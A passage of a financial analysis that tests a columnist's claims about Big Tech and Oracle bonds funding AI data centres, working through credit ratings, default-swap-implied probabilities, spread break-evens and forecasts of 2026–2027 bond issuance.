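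Much of that revenue depends on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle. Oracle commits to paying for buildings and equipment, then rents out the computing power. Quirke points out that Oracle would still owe the full amount if OpenAI paid late or paid less.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell computing to AI companies, but they have larger financial reserves than Oracle and enormous computing needs of their own that could take up spare data-centre capacity. 董 reports this comparison by S&P in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. S&P still thinks that a collapse of OpenAI would hit the three companies' balance sheets hard.

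S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, on 9 July 2026. On 2 November, Moody's kept Oracle at Baa2, one step higher than S&P's rating, with a negative outlook. Moody's cited the scale of the spending, uncertainty about funding and the dependence on OpenAI, according to *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a news item on the Chinese site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Fitch, the third big agency, was expected to rate Oracle's new notes BBB, level with Moody's, according to 金融界's report *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026).

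The gap between the agencies' ratings gives Oracle some protection. Bloomberg's main index of American corporate bonds, which includes $117 billion of Oracle's debt, uses the middle of the three ratings. One more cut from S&P would not remove Oracle from the index unless Moody's or Fitch also lowered its own rating by two steps.

Some people think Oracle should already be rated junk. Koharki (2026), who teaches accounting at Purdue University, criticizes S&P's forecasts in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. He notes that S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise by 412% between 2022 and 2028, but its interest costs to rise by only 271%. Koharki argues that for this to happen, the interest rate Oracle pays would have to fall sharply while its finances get worse.

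The forecasts do imply a drop of more than a quarter in interest per dollar of debt, but this could have other explanations. Companies can add interest on unfinished buildings to the cost of the buildings instead of reporting it as an expense, and debt raised late in a year incurs only a few months' interest in that year. Koharki has stronger evidence from a call after the downgrade, when S&P said that Oracle's figures were not investment-grade at the time. S&P kept Oracle at investment grade because it expects the AI contracts to produce cash from their third year.

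According to Koharki, S&P could lower Oracle's rating again if the company's debt rises relative to EBITDA or if its free cash flow isn't positive in 2028. Oracle may miss the cash flow target by a year on its own timetable, unless S&P has since extended the deadline. Oracle expects capital expenditure to peak in this fiscal year and the next, which ends in May 2028, and tells investors that the buildout will pay for itself by fiscal 2029.

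Oracle has also changed its funding plans. In February, it said it did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026 and stressed its commitment to an investment-grade rating. In late October, it pledged to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. Days later, it set out to raise the full $20 billion from bonds and new shares, as Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reported. Once it has raised that money, Oracle can keep its pledge only by raising no more financing for AI for the remaining three and a half years.

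Half of the November money came from shareholders, which helps the bondholders. EconoTimes reports that Oracle sold 86.2 million shares at $116, 11.2% below the last closing price. Oracle has nearly three billion shares, so the sale diluted existing shareholders by only about 3%. It could do this several more times if its share price held up.

The price of default insurance has risen with each of these worries. Dow Jones reports that the cost of five-year cover on Oracle's debt rose from 0.43% a year in August 2025 to 2.13% in August 2026. It reached a record 3.85% on 4 December 2026, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a digest of a Reuters story. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. The cost of cover rose by about 0.21 percentage points that day, so most of the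 increase since August came before the news.

A credit default swap price can be turned into a rough probability of default. If *s* is the yearly price and *R* is the share of their money that lenders would recover, the probability of a default within five years is about

$$1-e^{-5s/(1-R)}$$

Traders usually assume that *R* is 40%.

| | Yearly price of cover | Implied chance of default within five years |
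|---|---|---|
| Oracle, August 2025 | 0.43% | 3.5% |
| Oracle, August 2026 | 2.13% | 16% |
| Oracle, 4 December 2026 | 3.85% | 27% |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | 0.56% | 4.6% |

These probabilities are too high to take literally. Hardly anyone thinks Alphabet has a one in twenty chance of default by 2031. The price of cover is higher than default risk alone would justify because sellers charge for taking on risk as well as for expected losses, and some buyers use Oracle swaps to hedge against a fall in AI companies generally. The change over time is more informative. Cover on Oracle's debt costs about nine times what it did in August 2025, while the cost of cover on Alphabet's rose by about 70% in the year to August 2026.

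### What would have to go wrong

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta would probably default in the next several years only if AI failed to pay off and their older businesses collapsed as well. Suppose one of them reached a leverage ratio of 1.1 and then lost half its EBITDA. Its ratio would rise to 2.2, still below the median for listed American companies, and interest at 5.7% would take about an eighth of the remaining EBITDA. The company could stop most new construction and pay its lenders with income from advertising, software or shopping.

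Leases and guarantees make that less reassuring than it sounds, particularly at Amazon, which has sold the most bonds and already spends more than its operations bring in. But the likely harm to bondholders is a downgrade from a very high rating to a fairly high one. Moody's analysts, quoted by Axios in July, still thought credit metrics were "very strong for most of these companies", although they saw a material shift in how the balance sheets were structured. Vanjani's second premise holds for these four companies, at least for bonds that mature within about ten years, but nobody can say much about whether Alphabet will be able to repay a bond due next century.

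Losing OpenAI as a customer could put Oracle in serious trouble. If OpenAI stopped paying and Oracle couldn't find other tenants, Oracle would still have the leases and the debt, but not the revenue that was supposed to cover them. On the May forecasts, halving capital expenditure would only bring Oracle's free cash flow to about zero, even with OpenAI still paying. Without those payments, Oracle would need to sell shares just after the news had sharply lowered their price.

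Even then, default would not be certain. Oracle has a long-established software business, and at November's sale price its shares were worth roughly $340 billion, several times the value of its bonds. It could also renegotiate with landlords, who would have few other tenants to choose from. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote in July that Oracle was not about to fall to junk, partly because it could raise equity, but that the longer-term risk depended on how well it carried out its plans and earned money from them. 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026), a report from a Chinese news agency, quotes the note. Insurance against default on Oracle's debt then cost about half what it does now.

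Over the next two or three years, a default still looks unlikely, but a downgrade to junk is a real possibility. A downgrade would hurt bondholders because some funds limited to investment-grade bonds would have to sell. Vanjani was right to single Oracle out, but by December its bonds no longer warranted the same reassurance about default as Microsoft's.

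## Does the extra yield pay for the risk?

Whether a bond is worth buying depends on how much more it yields than a Treasury, as well as on how likely the company is to default. So even though Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are unlikely to default, Vanjani could still be right that the extra yield on their bonds doesn't make up for the added risk.

Guy LeBas, a bond strategist at the American firm Janney Capital Management, made this distinction in Axios' *How to pick out the good kind of tech debt*. LeBas thought the risks at the strongest hyperscalers were "pretty modest", but said, "The worst risk I ever take is when I'm not paid well." Investment-grade bonds with exposure to tech therefore worried LeBas slightly more than private loans to companies did, because the private loans paid more.

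### How much could go wrong before a Treasury did better

The risks that the bonds' extra yield would cover depend on how long the investor plans to hold the bond. Comparing the ten-year yields in Vanjani's column with the 4.17% on Treasuries is enough to work them out.

A fund that reports its results every year cares about the bond's price at the end of that year. Over the year, the bond earns its spread, *s*, on top of what the Treasury earns. If the spread widens by *w*, the bond's price falls by about *D* × *w* compared with the Treasury's, where *D* is the bond's duration at the end of the year. The fund would have done just as well with the Treasury if

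$$w=\frac{s}{D}$$

After a year, a ten-year bond has nine years left and a duration of about 7. Meta's spread was 0.75 points, so if it widened by only 0.11 points, the fall in the bond's price would cancel the year's extra income.

For an insurer that will hold the bond to maturity, only default matters. The formula for default swap prices works here too, with ten years instead of five and the same 40% recovery. With *s* as a decimal, the spread just covers the expected losses if the chance of a default within ten years is about

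$$1-e^{-10s/0.6}$$

The table applies both formulas to the yields in Vanjani's column.

| | Ten-year yield | Spread, in points | Widening that cancels one year's extra income, in points | Ten-year chance of default that cancels the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.22% | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Amazon | 4.69% | 0.52 | 0.07 | 8% |
| Alphabet | 4.69% | 0.52 | 0.07 | 8% |
| Meta | 4.92% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 12% |
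| Oracle | 5.78% | 1.61 | 0.23 | 24% |

Spreads have widened by up to 0.6 percentage points since mid-September, which is more than twice Oracle's one-year break-even and over five times Meta's.

The 0.6 is the top of a range and probably describes Oracle, but the smaller moves were also large enough to matter. Yuri Seliger of Bank of America, quoted by Fortune (2025), put the widening between 1 September and 14 November at 0.48 points for Oracle, 0.15 for Meta and 0.10 for Alphabet. In those eleven weeks, each company's spread widened by more than its break-even for a full year. Someone who bought in September had an even smaller margin than this comparison suggests, because the table uses January's spreads.

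Microsoft's bond yielded only 0.05 percentage points more than a Treasury, so owning it was much like owning a Treasury that is slightly harder to sell.

A one-year holding period is a hard test, though. Someone who holds Meta's bond for five years collects 3.75 points of extra income, and by then the bond has a duration of only about 4.4, so the spread would have to widen by 0.85 points to cancel that income. If investors' opinion of the company doesn't change, a ten-year bond's spread should also shrink as it gets closer to maturity, because investors usually accept lower spreads on shorter bonds. Murugaboopathy (2026) analysed the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for Reuters and gives a median spread of 0.40 points for bonds of two to four years, 0.60 for five to seven years and 1.18 for more than twenty.

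In January, then, Vanjani's premise was strong for a fund manager who has to answer for prices every year, but much weaker for an investor who could wait ten years. That investor would have earned less on average than with a Treasury only if Alphabet had at least an 8% chance of defaulting by 2036, and a probability that high is hard to justify.

### Why spreads are larger than default losses

The extra yield on corporate bonds almost always exceeds the expected losses from default, so the fact that Alphabet's did too doesn't mean its bonds were cheap.

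Across the investment-grade market as a whole, the spread is much larger than the expected loss from defaults. At the default rate implied by Dow Jones, under 0.04% a year, lenders would lose about 0.02 percentage points a year if they lost 60% on each default. The average investment-grade spread in late November 2026 was in the high 70s of basis points, according to Brill, more than thirty times that loss.

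Economists call this the credit spread puzzle. In *How Much of the Corporate-Treasury Yield Spread Is Due to Credit Risk?* (2012), Jing-Zhi Huang and Ming Huang found that default risk explains only a small part of the spread on investment-grade bonds, and much more of it on junk bonds. In *Corporate Bond Default Risk* (2011), Kay Giesecke and colleagues studied American corporate bonds back to 1866, a period that includes the railway failures of the 1870s, and found that spreads were about twice as large as default losses.

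Part of the rest compensates investors for uncertainty. Suppose an investor owns a hundred bonds, each with a 1% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, there will be three or fewer about 98% of the time, and the investor can treat the losses as a running cost. If all hundred companies instead depend on the same thing, so that they survive or fail together, the average loss is the same, but there is a 1% chance of losing most of the money at once. Most people would want a higher yield to take that risk.

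Hyperscaler bonds fall between these two cases. If AI disappoints, all five companies will suffer in the same year, so spreading money across them protects an investor less than usual. The same event would also hurt the investor's shares, because hyperscalers make up about 20% of the S&P 500 by value.

Prices already show some sign of this. Manish Kabra, a strategist at the French bank Société Générale, compared changes in the cost of default cover on hyperscalers with changes in their share prices relative to expected profits. Dow Jones reports that the correlation was −0.29 over roughly five years, but −0.49 from October 2025 to August 2026. The cost of default cover had therefore tended more strongly to rise when share valuations fell. The more recent correlation is still only moderate, and it comes from less than a year of data.

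Another part of the spread compensates investors for holding bonds that are harder to sell than Treasuries. An investor can sell a Treasury at almost any time for very close to its quoted price, but usually has to accept a bit less for a corporate bond, and perhaps a lot less in a panic. This part of the spread is probably small for hyperscaler bonds, because the issues are very large and many funds own them.

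Peter Feldhütter and Stephen Schaefer dispute that there is a puzzle. In *The Myth of the Credit Spread Puzzle* (2018), they argue that a standard model based on Merton's matches average investment-grade spreads well if it uses default rates from a much longer history. Defaults are rare and tend to cluster, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence of how likely they are. If they are right, some of what looks like a bonus is payment for the risk of a bad period, which the last 26 years happened not to include but an AI bust could bring.

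A low chance of default doesn't show on its own that a bond is fairly priced, so it helps to compare its spread with what other borrowers pay. In November 2025 the average spread on investment-grade bonds was about 0.85 percentage points, according to Unmack's article. Two months later Amazon and Alphabet paid 0.52 and Meta paid 0.75. All three had far better credit ratings than the average investment-grade company, so lower spreads made sense. These figures aren't evidence that the bonds were either a bargain or obviously overpriced in January.

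### What happened to spreads after January

Hyperscaler debt prices have changed a great deal since then, while investment-grade prices overall have hardly moved. The table lists the available measures, which cover different bonds and can't be joined into one series.

| | Earlier spread, in points | Later spread, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's basket of hyperscaler bonds | 0.50 (September 2025) | 0.78 (November 2025) |
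| Average hyperscaler bond due in 2035 | 0.44 (August 2025) | 1.05 (August 2026) |
| Meta's new dollar bonds, longest maturity | About 1.3 (April 2026) | 2.2 (November 2026) |
| Investment-grade bonds in general | About 0.85 (November 2025) | High 0.70s (November 2026) |

The figures for the basket come from *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025), which The Irish Times reprinted from the Financial Times. The figures for the bonds due in 2035 come from Dow Jones.

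The 2035 bonds yielded 4.75% on average in August 2025 and 5.7% a year later. The wider spread accounted for 0.61 points of that rise, and higher Treasury yields for the other 0.34. For someone who bought in August 2025, the spread could widen by only about 0.06 points before the bonds fell behind Treasuries. It widened by ten times that, which left the bonds nearly 4% behind.

January's buyers also did poorly, as the extra yield did not pay for the risk over the seven months after the column appeared. The simple average of the five spreads in the column is 0.69 points, so a rise to 1.05 is a widening of about 0.36 points, well above even Oracle's break-even. The two averages may weight the companies differently, but the widening exceeds the break-even by too much for that to change the conclusion.

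Murugaboopathy's figures show a smaller increase, with the median spread in each group of maturities only about 0.10 points wider in 2026 than in 2025. Oracle may account for part of the difference, because a few very high spreads raise an average much more than a median. But Oracle wasn't the only company affected. Of 91 bonds that the four companies had issued in 2026, 78 were trading at higher yields on 28 July than when they were sold, and the median rise was about 0.22 points.

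The bonds due in 2056 that Meta sold in November offered 2.2 points more than Treasuries, according to *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The gap was nearly 0.9 points wider than on the debt Meta sold in April. A bond of that length has a duration of around 12, so a 0.9-point rise in the gap takes about 11% off its price. Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) gives coupons of 5.85% on the notes due in 2031 and 6.25% on those due in 2033, both well above the 4.92% that Meta's ten-year bonds yielded in January.

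Lenders have some reason to charge Meta more than before. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's rating to negative on 30 October, and Meta's free cash flow has turned slightly negative. Ehsan compares the euro bonds that Meta and Alphabet sold within two days of each other in early November. At similar maturities, Meta's spreads over a standard euro interest rate (not over Treasuries) were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's. On bonds of about eighteen years, Meta's spread was 2.63 percentage points and Alphabet's was 1.85.

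The difference is hard to reconcile with advice that treats the five companies as one group. Investors who think Meta is taking too much risk can accept a lower yield from Alphabet, while those who think the market has overreacted can earn an extra 0.78 percentage points a year by lending to Meta.

Oracle's lenders were the most clearly underpaid. In February, Oracle sold five-year bonds at 1.15 percentage points over Treasuries, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. That spread compensates lenders for about a 9% chance of default within five years. In December, the price of insurance against an Oracle default implied a 27% chance. That figure is too high to take literally, for the reasons given earlier, but insuring one of those bonds in December would have cost more than three times its original spread every year. Almost all of Vanjani's evidence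 for the third premise was about Oracle, the company for which the premise has held up best.

The average investment-grade spread rose by only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). In January, hyperscalers other than Oracle paid less than the average investment-grade borrower. By August, the average hyperscaler bond due in 2035 paid more than the investment-grade average, although most hyperscalers still had much better ratings than the average borrower in that group.

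### Whether the new prices are high enough

Mohit Mittal, who runs PIMCO's core bond strategies, thought in August that lenders were getting a better deal than shareholders. Mittal said someone earning 7% on a bond would need at least 10% from the shares to prefer them. In an interview quoted by Dow Jones, Mittal said "a lot of things need to go right" for the shares to return more than 7% a year for ten years, while lenders would do worse only if a lot went wrong.

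Mittal comes to the opposite conclusion from Vanjani without disputing Vanjani's reasoning. Shareholders still have unlimited upside, but Mittal thinks a high enough fixed return is worth more than the chance of larger gains.

Mittal may be too pessimistic about the shares. To return 7% a year for ten years, Meta's shares would have to rise from about $1.4 trillion in early November to roughly $2.7 trillion by 2036, less whatever Meta paid in dividends. They would get there if profits grew by 7% a year and investors continued to pay 23 times earnings. Ehsan reports that Meta's revenue grew by 26% in the year to the third quarter, but it is harder to tell whether profits can grow by 7% a year once Meta has to account for the cost of all its chips.

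Investors could also get most of this yield without lending to a hyperscaler. When the average 2035 bond yielded 5.7%, a ten-year Treasury yielded about 4.65%, more than four-fifths as much. Mittal gives a good reason to prefer bonds to shares, but it is a weaker reason to prefer Meta's bonds to Treasuries, which is the comparison in Vanjani's third premise. PIMCO also has a stake in the answer because it was a major buyer of the bonds that paid for Meta's Hyperion campus.

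Buyers who acted on Mittal's view straight away soon had a mark-to-market loss. By early October the ten-year Treasury yielded 5.33%, its highest since 2002, according to 卜's article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *美银Hartnett：2000年3月“科网泡沫”峰值前6个月，只有科技和通信板块在涨，和当下“如出一辙”*. The rise in Treasury yields alone would have cut the price of a bond with a duration of 7 by almost 5%. Someone who bought for ten years of income at 7% still gets that income, but could have had more by waiting.

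Michael Hartnett, the chief investment strategist at Bank of America, became interested in the bonds later, at lower prices. In early October he called AI the biggest bubble since the railways and advised clients to start buying bonds. The article says he meant Treasuries, and lists the price of insurance against an Oracle default among the warning signs.

By the end of the month Hartnett's team was recommending technology bonds too. The bank's note of 29 October called them "diamonds in the rough", according to 卜 (2026) in *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆，科技股真正的解压窗口要等到明年*. American investment-grade technology bonds had fallen further behind the rest of the investment-grade market than at any time in 30 years. Long-term bonds from Meta, Amazon, Google and the chip designer Nvidia mostly yielded between 6% and 8%.

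The bank recommends the bonds because they have become cheap, not because it has become more confident about the companies' finances. In the same note, it forecasts that hyperscalers' free cash flow will drop from $240 billion in 2024 to minus $180 billion in 2027. An investor can agree with most of what Vanjani wrote about risk in January and still buy the bonds at October's prices.

However, a poor past return doesn't prove that a bond is cheap, and Bank of America has seen value in these bonds too early before. In November 2025 its analysts already thought the wider spreads were potentially attractive, according to the Investing.com report *Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt* (2025). They expected the companies to sell about $100 billion of bonds in 2026 and to pay for most of their investment with their own cash. By late October 2026 the bank had counted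 $182 billion of bond sales, and spreads were much wider.

At a spread of 2.2 points and a duration of 12, Meta's thirty-year bond breaks even with a Treasury over a year if its spread widens by about 0.18 points, compared with 0.11 for the January ten-year bond. The new prices offer more protection, but Meta's long-term spread had just widened by nearly 0.9 points in about six months, so a fund manager with a one-year horizon could still easily lose money.

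The same spread is far more attractive to an investor who can hold the bond until 2056. Meta's chance of defaulting by then would have to be about two in three for default losses to cancel out the extra yield. A technology company's fortunes can change greatly in thirty years, and the investor also deserves some compensation for uncertainty, but two in three is a high threshold. At these prices, it is hard to argue that the yield is too low for every investor.

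At the end of November, Brill wrote that yields in technology and AI could be a "generational opportunity", but that Invesco was holding back some cash because much of the buildout still needed financing and prices would probably fall further. Brill disagrees with Vanjani about when to buy, and assumes that the extra yield will eventually be high enough to justify the risk.

A manager can also accept that hyperscaler bonds are reasonably priced and still buy something else. In *Artemis's Snowden* (Portfolio Adviser, August 2026), Stephen Snowden, head of fixed income at the fund manager Artemis, replied to a client who thought spreads on Alphabet and Microsoft bonds were too wide for such strong companies. Snowden preferred the bonds of a software provider and a data centre company.

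## Can the bond market absorb this much borrowing?

Even a company that is certain to repay its debts can sell so many bonds that their price falls. Vanjani's fourth premise is that hyperscalers will do this, and the headline adds that AI bonds could "devour" the credit markets. The premise has held up well in 2026, because the companies sold about twice as many dollar bonds as Bank of America had forecast and had to offer higher yields to do it. But the headline hasn't come true, since the average investment-grade spread was slightly lower in late November than a year earlier.

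### How new bonds lower the price of old ones

Large investors limit how much they lend to any one borrower. Suppose ten funds with $100 billion each can put up to 2% of their money into one company's bonds, or $20 billion in total. If they already own $18 billion and the company wants to sell another $10 billion, they can buy only $2 billion. The other $8 billion has to go to investors who didn't want the bonds at the old price. To attract them, the company has to offer a higher yield, so its spread widens even though nobody thinks it has become more likely to default.

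Some institutions are already close to such limits, says Loren Moran of the fund manager Wellington in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a September 2026 Reuters story carried by KSL. They reach them sooner because they also count the debts of related companies. For example, an investor who owns Meta's own bonds and the bonds that paid for its Hyperion campus may count both as lending to Meta.

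Banks have limits on their exposure too, and they buy credit default swaps to stay under them. MSCI, which compiles market indices, reports in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) that the cost of swaps on most hyperscalers has risen even more than the spreads on their bonds. MSCI thinks banks may be approaching the most hyperscaler business they can support.

Very long bonds have a smaller group of buyers, mainly insurers and pension funds, which want income that matches payments they have promised decades ahead. Those promises grow slowly, and hyperscalers have borrowed heavily from this group. Lotfi Karoui, a credit strategist at PIMCO, calculates in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* that by late May hyperscalers had sold about $32 billion of thirty-year dollar bonds in 2026, more than 30% of all investment-grade bonds of that length.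 Their share of ten-year bonds was only 13%. Karoui also finds that the gap between thirty-year and ten-year spreads has grown for hyperscalers compared with other non-financial companies.

Karoui sees this as a direct result of which maturities the companies have sold most. That is probably part of the reason, but lenders could also be worried about what an AI company will look like in 2056, and that worry would also widen thirty-year spreads more than ten-year ones.

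The new-issue concession, the extra yield that a new bond offers over the same borrower's existing ones, lowers the value of the bonds investors already own. Suppose a company's ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 0.80 points, and it has to offer 0.95 to sell another $10 billion. The old bonds then fall in price until their spread is also 0.95 points, a loss of about 1.2% at a duration of 8. If the company has $50 billion of similar bonds outstanding, their owners lose $600 million in total, while the company pays only an extra $15 million a year on its new debt.

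The concession sometimes fades after the sale, and the old bonds recover. But Nick Elfner of the investment firm Breckinridge told Reuters that a number of hyperscaler deals had traded poorly afterwards. He also said that companies had damaged confidence by unexpectedly selling more bonds a few months after their last sale.

The prices of existing bonds can fall even before a company sells new ones. Spreads typically widen gradually as investors come to expect more bonds from the same company, according to *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*, a note from the American bank BNY. Investors who think Amazon will sell more bonds in three months want a higher yield now to compensate for the price fall they expect then. So a forecast of heavy borrowing, such as the one in Vanjani's column, matters even to investors who don't plan to buy the new bonds.

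### Why index funds buy more as a company borrows more

A bond index fund tries to match an index's return by holding the same bonds in the same proportions. Most bond indices weight each borrower by the market value of its bonds. A company's weight therefore rises when it borrows, whereas its weight in a share index rises when investors think it is worth more.

Suppose an index covers $1,000 billion of bonds and one company owes $20 billion of that, or 2%. If it borrows another $20 billion, its weight becomes

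$$\frac{40}{1{,}020}\approx3.9\%$$

An index fund worth $100 billion now has to own $3.9 billion of the company's bonds instead of $2 billion, regardless of what its managers think of data centres. Unless investors give the fund more money, it has to sell $1.9 billion of other companies' bonds to pay for the additional bonds.

So the fund helps the company sell its bonds but doesn't help the market as a whole absorb them. Other investors still have to supply the full $20 billion, partly by buying the bonds the fund sold. In this way, Amazon's borrowing can slightly lower the price of a drug company's bonds.

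Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together rose from 2.2% to 4.1% of Bloomberg's main index of American corporate bonds in the year to April 2026, according to the investment firm Breckinridge (2026). A manager who kept 3% of a fund in those four companies throughout the year would have started overweight and finished underweight. Managers whose clients compare them with the index therefore feel some pressure to buy, even if they dislike the bonds.

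*The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (Karoui, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers together made up 4.8% of the dollar bond index by August. That is small compared with their share of the S&P 500, which is about 20%. But the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, expects that tech borrowing could bring concentration in the bond market closer to that of the stock market. Bondholders would not get the upside that shareholders get when a few companies dominate their index.

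### What the $852 billion estimate assumes

Nate Liddle's estimate of $852 billion in new debt assumes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each borrow until their leverage ratio reaches 1 in 2030.

The result depends heavily on how fast EBITDA grows. The simple average of the four leverage ratios in the column is 0.46. If the companies' combined EBITDA starts at *E* and grows by a fraction *g* each year for five years, the new debt is roughly

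$$E\left[(1+g)^5-0.46\right]$$

The table uses $600 billion for *E*, a round figure close to what the four companies earned in 2025.

| Yearly growth in EBITDA | EBITDA in 2030 | New debt by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600 billion | $324 billion |
| 10% | $966 billion | $690 billion |
| 13.5% | $1,130 billion | $854 billion |
| 20% | $1,493 billion | $1,217 billion |
| 30% | $2,228 billion | $1,952 billion |

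Liddle's figure therefore implies EBITDA growth of about 13% or 14% a year. At 30% a year, the rate forecast for 2026 to 2029 in Brill's article, the same rule would allow more than twice as much borrowing.

This makes $852 billion an odd measure of danger, since it is largest when the companies are doing best and can carry more debt. If AI disappoints and EBITDA stops growing, a ratio of 1 allows only $324 billion of borrowing. The companies might borrow more than that, but the ratio would then rise above 1 and lenders would have to worry about default as well as supply.

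The companies don't have to reach a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 1 either, but the assumption that they will looks less arbitrary than it did in January. Since the end of 2024, hyperscalers have added about $1.13 of debt for every extra dollar of EBITDA, which moves them toward that ratio.

Liddle's other result, that technology would go from 10.5% to about 22% of the investment-grade market, is harder to reproduce. In a $9 trillion market, a 10.5% share is $945 billion. Adding $852 billion of new debt gives

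$$\frac{945+852}{9{,}000+852}\approx18\%$$

The column doesn't name an index or describe the calculation. One way to get 22% is to assume a $7.4 trillion market and leave the new debt out of the total. The $852 billion then adds 11.5 percentage points to the original 10.5%. A benchmark index could plausibly be that size, since these indexes usually exclude small bonds and bonds close to maturity.

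Another way is to keep the $9 trillion market and assume that Oracle and other technology companies add about $475 billion of their own. The column doesn't mention that assumption, so the fixed total seems the more likely explanation.

If so, 22% is a little too high, because the new bonds also make the whole market bigger. If they are included in the total, technology would reach 19.7% of a market that started at $7.4 trillion. If other borrowers' debt also grew by 3% a year for five years, the share would be about 17.5%.

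But the mistake would barely affect Vanjani's comparison with banks. With no net new borrowing, the banks' share would also fall, from 23% to 20.6%, and technology would still nearly catch up with them.

The comparison with banks also gives some reason for optimism, because investors already accept one sector making up almost a quarter of the market. But the new technology debt would come from only four companies. A fund can lend a lot to banks by spreading its money over dozens of them, whereas it would reach its limit on lending to Amazon much sooner.

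### How much the companies sold in 2026

Forecasts of borrowing for 2026 ranged from about $100 billion to nearly $570 billion, mostly because they included different things. Some covered only the five hyperscalers, while others added chipmakers, power companies or other borrowers connected with AI. Some included only dollar bonds.

The table compares forecasts with actual sales. The forecasts come from Bank of America, LPL Financial's *AI's New Frontier* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Euronext (2026), City AM's *Big Tech's AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026) and Zawya (2026). The sales figures come from the fund manager Vanguard, in Resnick (2026), in *How AI-Related Debt is Changing the Bond Market*, from Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), and from Bank of America and Brill.

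| | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts for 2026** | | |
| Bank of America, November 2025 | Hyperscalers' bonds | About $100 billion |
| LPL Financial, early 2026 | Hyperscalers' bonds, minus those they repay | $130–150 billion |
| BNP Paribas | Hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds | $250 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, January | US investment-grade bonds of hyperscalers and related sectors | About $400 billion |
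| Morgan Stanley, after May | AI-related debt worldwide | Nearly $570 billion |
| **Sales in 2026** | | |
| Vanguard, to 31 July | Hyperscalers' bonds | $132 billion |
| AMRO, to 30 September | Hyperscalers' dollar debt | About $160 billion |
| Bank of America, to late October | Hyperscalers' bonds | $182 billion |
| Brill, published 30 November | Hyperscalers' bonds in all currencies | About $229 billion |

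Sources disagree even on the total for a year that is over. Vanguard puts the five companies' 2025 bond sales at $93 billion and Bank of America puts them at $121 billion, so a gap of $10 billion or $20 billion between two rows of the table means little.

Bank of America's forecast was too low. In March, Amazon sold about $54 billion of bonds at once, according to Tracy, more than half of what the bank had expected from all five companies in the whole year. In November, Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds and Oracle sold $10 billion. Adding those to the bank's late-October count gives $207 billion, about twice its forecast.

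The total in all currencies is higher still. Brill's dollar figures add up to $158 billion, almost the same as the count that AMRO, an economic research office for East and Southeast Asia, made at the end of September, so they probably leave out the November sales. The companies have sold about $265 billion of bonds this year, including the November dollar bonds and Meta's €9 billion of bonds but excluding Alphabet's November sales. BNP Paribas's figure was close to this total.

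Morgan Stanley's $400 billion forecast may also prove right under its wider definition. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) cites estimates of $250 billion in dollar bonds from hyperscalers, including SpaceX, by the end of the year, and around $400 billion with other technology and AI borrowers. Because the $400 billion covers more borrowers than Bank of America's $100 billion, the difference doesn't show that hyperscalers quadrupled their plans.

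None of these totals includes all the money the companies raise. Oracle raised half of its $20 billion in November by selling shares, which adds nothing to the bonds the market has to absorb. Counts of hyperscalers' bonds also leave out loans to data centre vehicles, but those loans compete for some of the same lenders' money.

Banks forecast much more borrowing in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell a record $420 billion of debt, 60% more than its estimate for 2026, KSL's story reports. BNP Paribas expects about $400 billion, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. In January, Bank of America warned that the companies could sell up to $950 billion of debt over three years, which could have seemed like a worst case at the time. If they sell $265 billion this year and $420 billion next year, they would reach that total by selling another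 $265 billion in 2028.

After that the pressure could ease. Resnick reports that analysts, on average, expect capital expenditure to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.08 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.15 trillion and $1.19 trillion a year until 2030. If spending levels off while earnings keep growing, the companies will need to borrow less, and Brill expects this to begin in 2028. But these forecasts have a poor record. In May, the average forecast for 2026 was closer to $690 billion.

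### The same companies in two currencies

Spreads on hyperscaler bonds rose as the companies sold more of them, but this doesn't prove that supply was the cause. Investors may instead have become more worried about AI. To separate the two explanations, it would help to compare the same company's bonds in two markets, only one of which had received a large amount of new debt.

Karoui's article on dollar and euro bonds comes close to this. Amazon and Alphabet have borrowed in both currencies. If Amazon defaulted, holders of its dollar and euro bonds would both be hurt, so a change in the chance of default should affect the two spreads about equally. By 4 August, hyperscalers had added nearly $120 billion to the dollar investment-grade index in 2026, net of bonds that left it, but only about €22 billion to the euro index.

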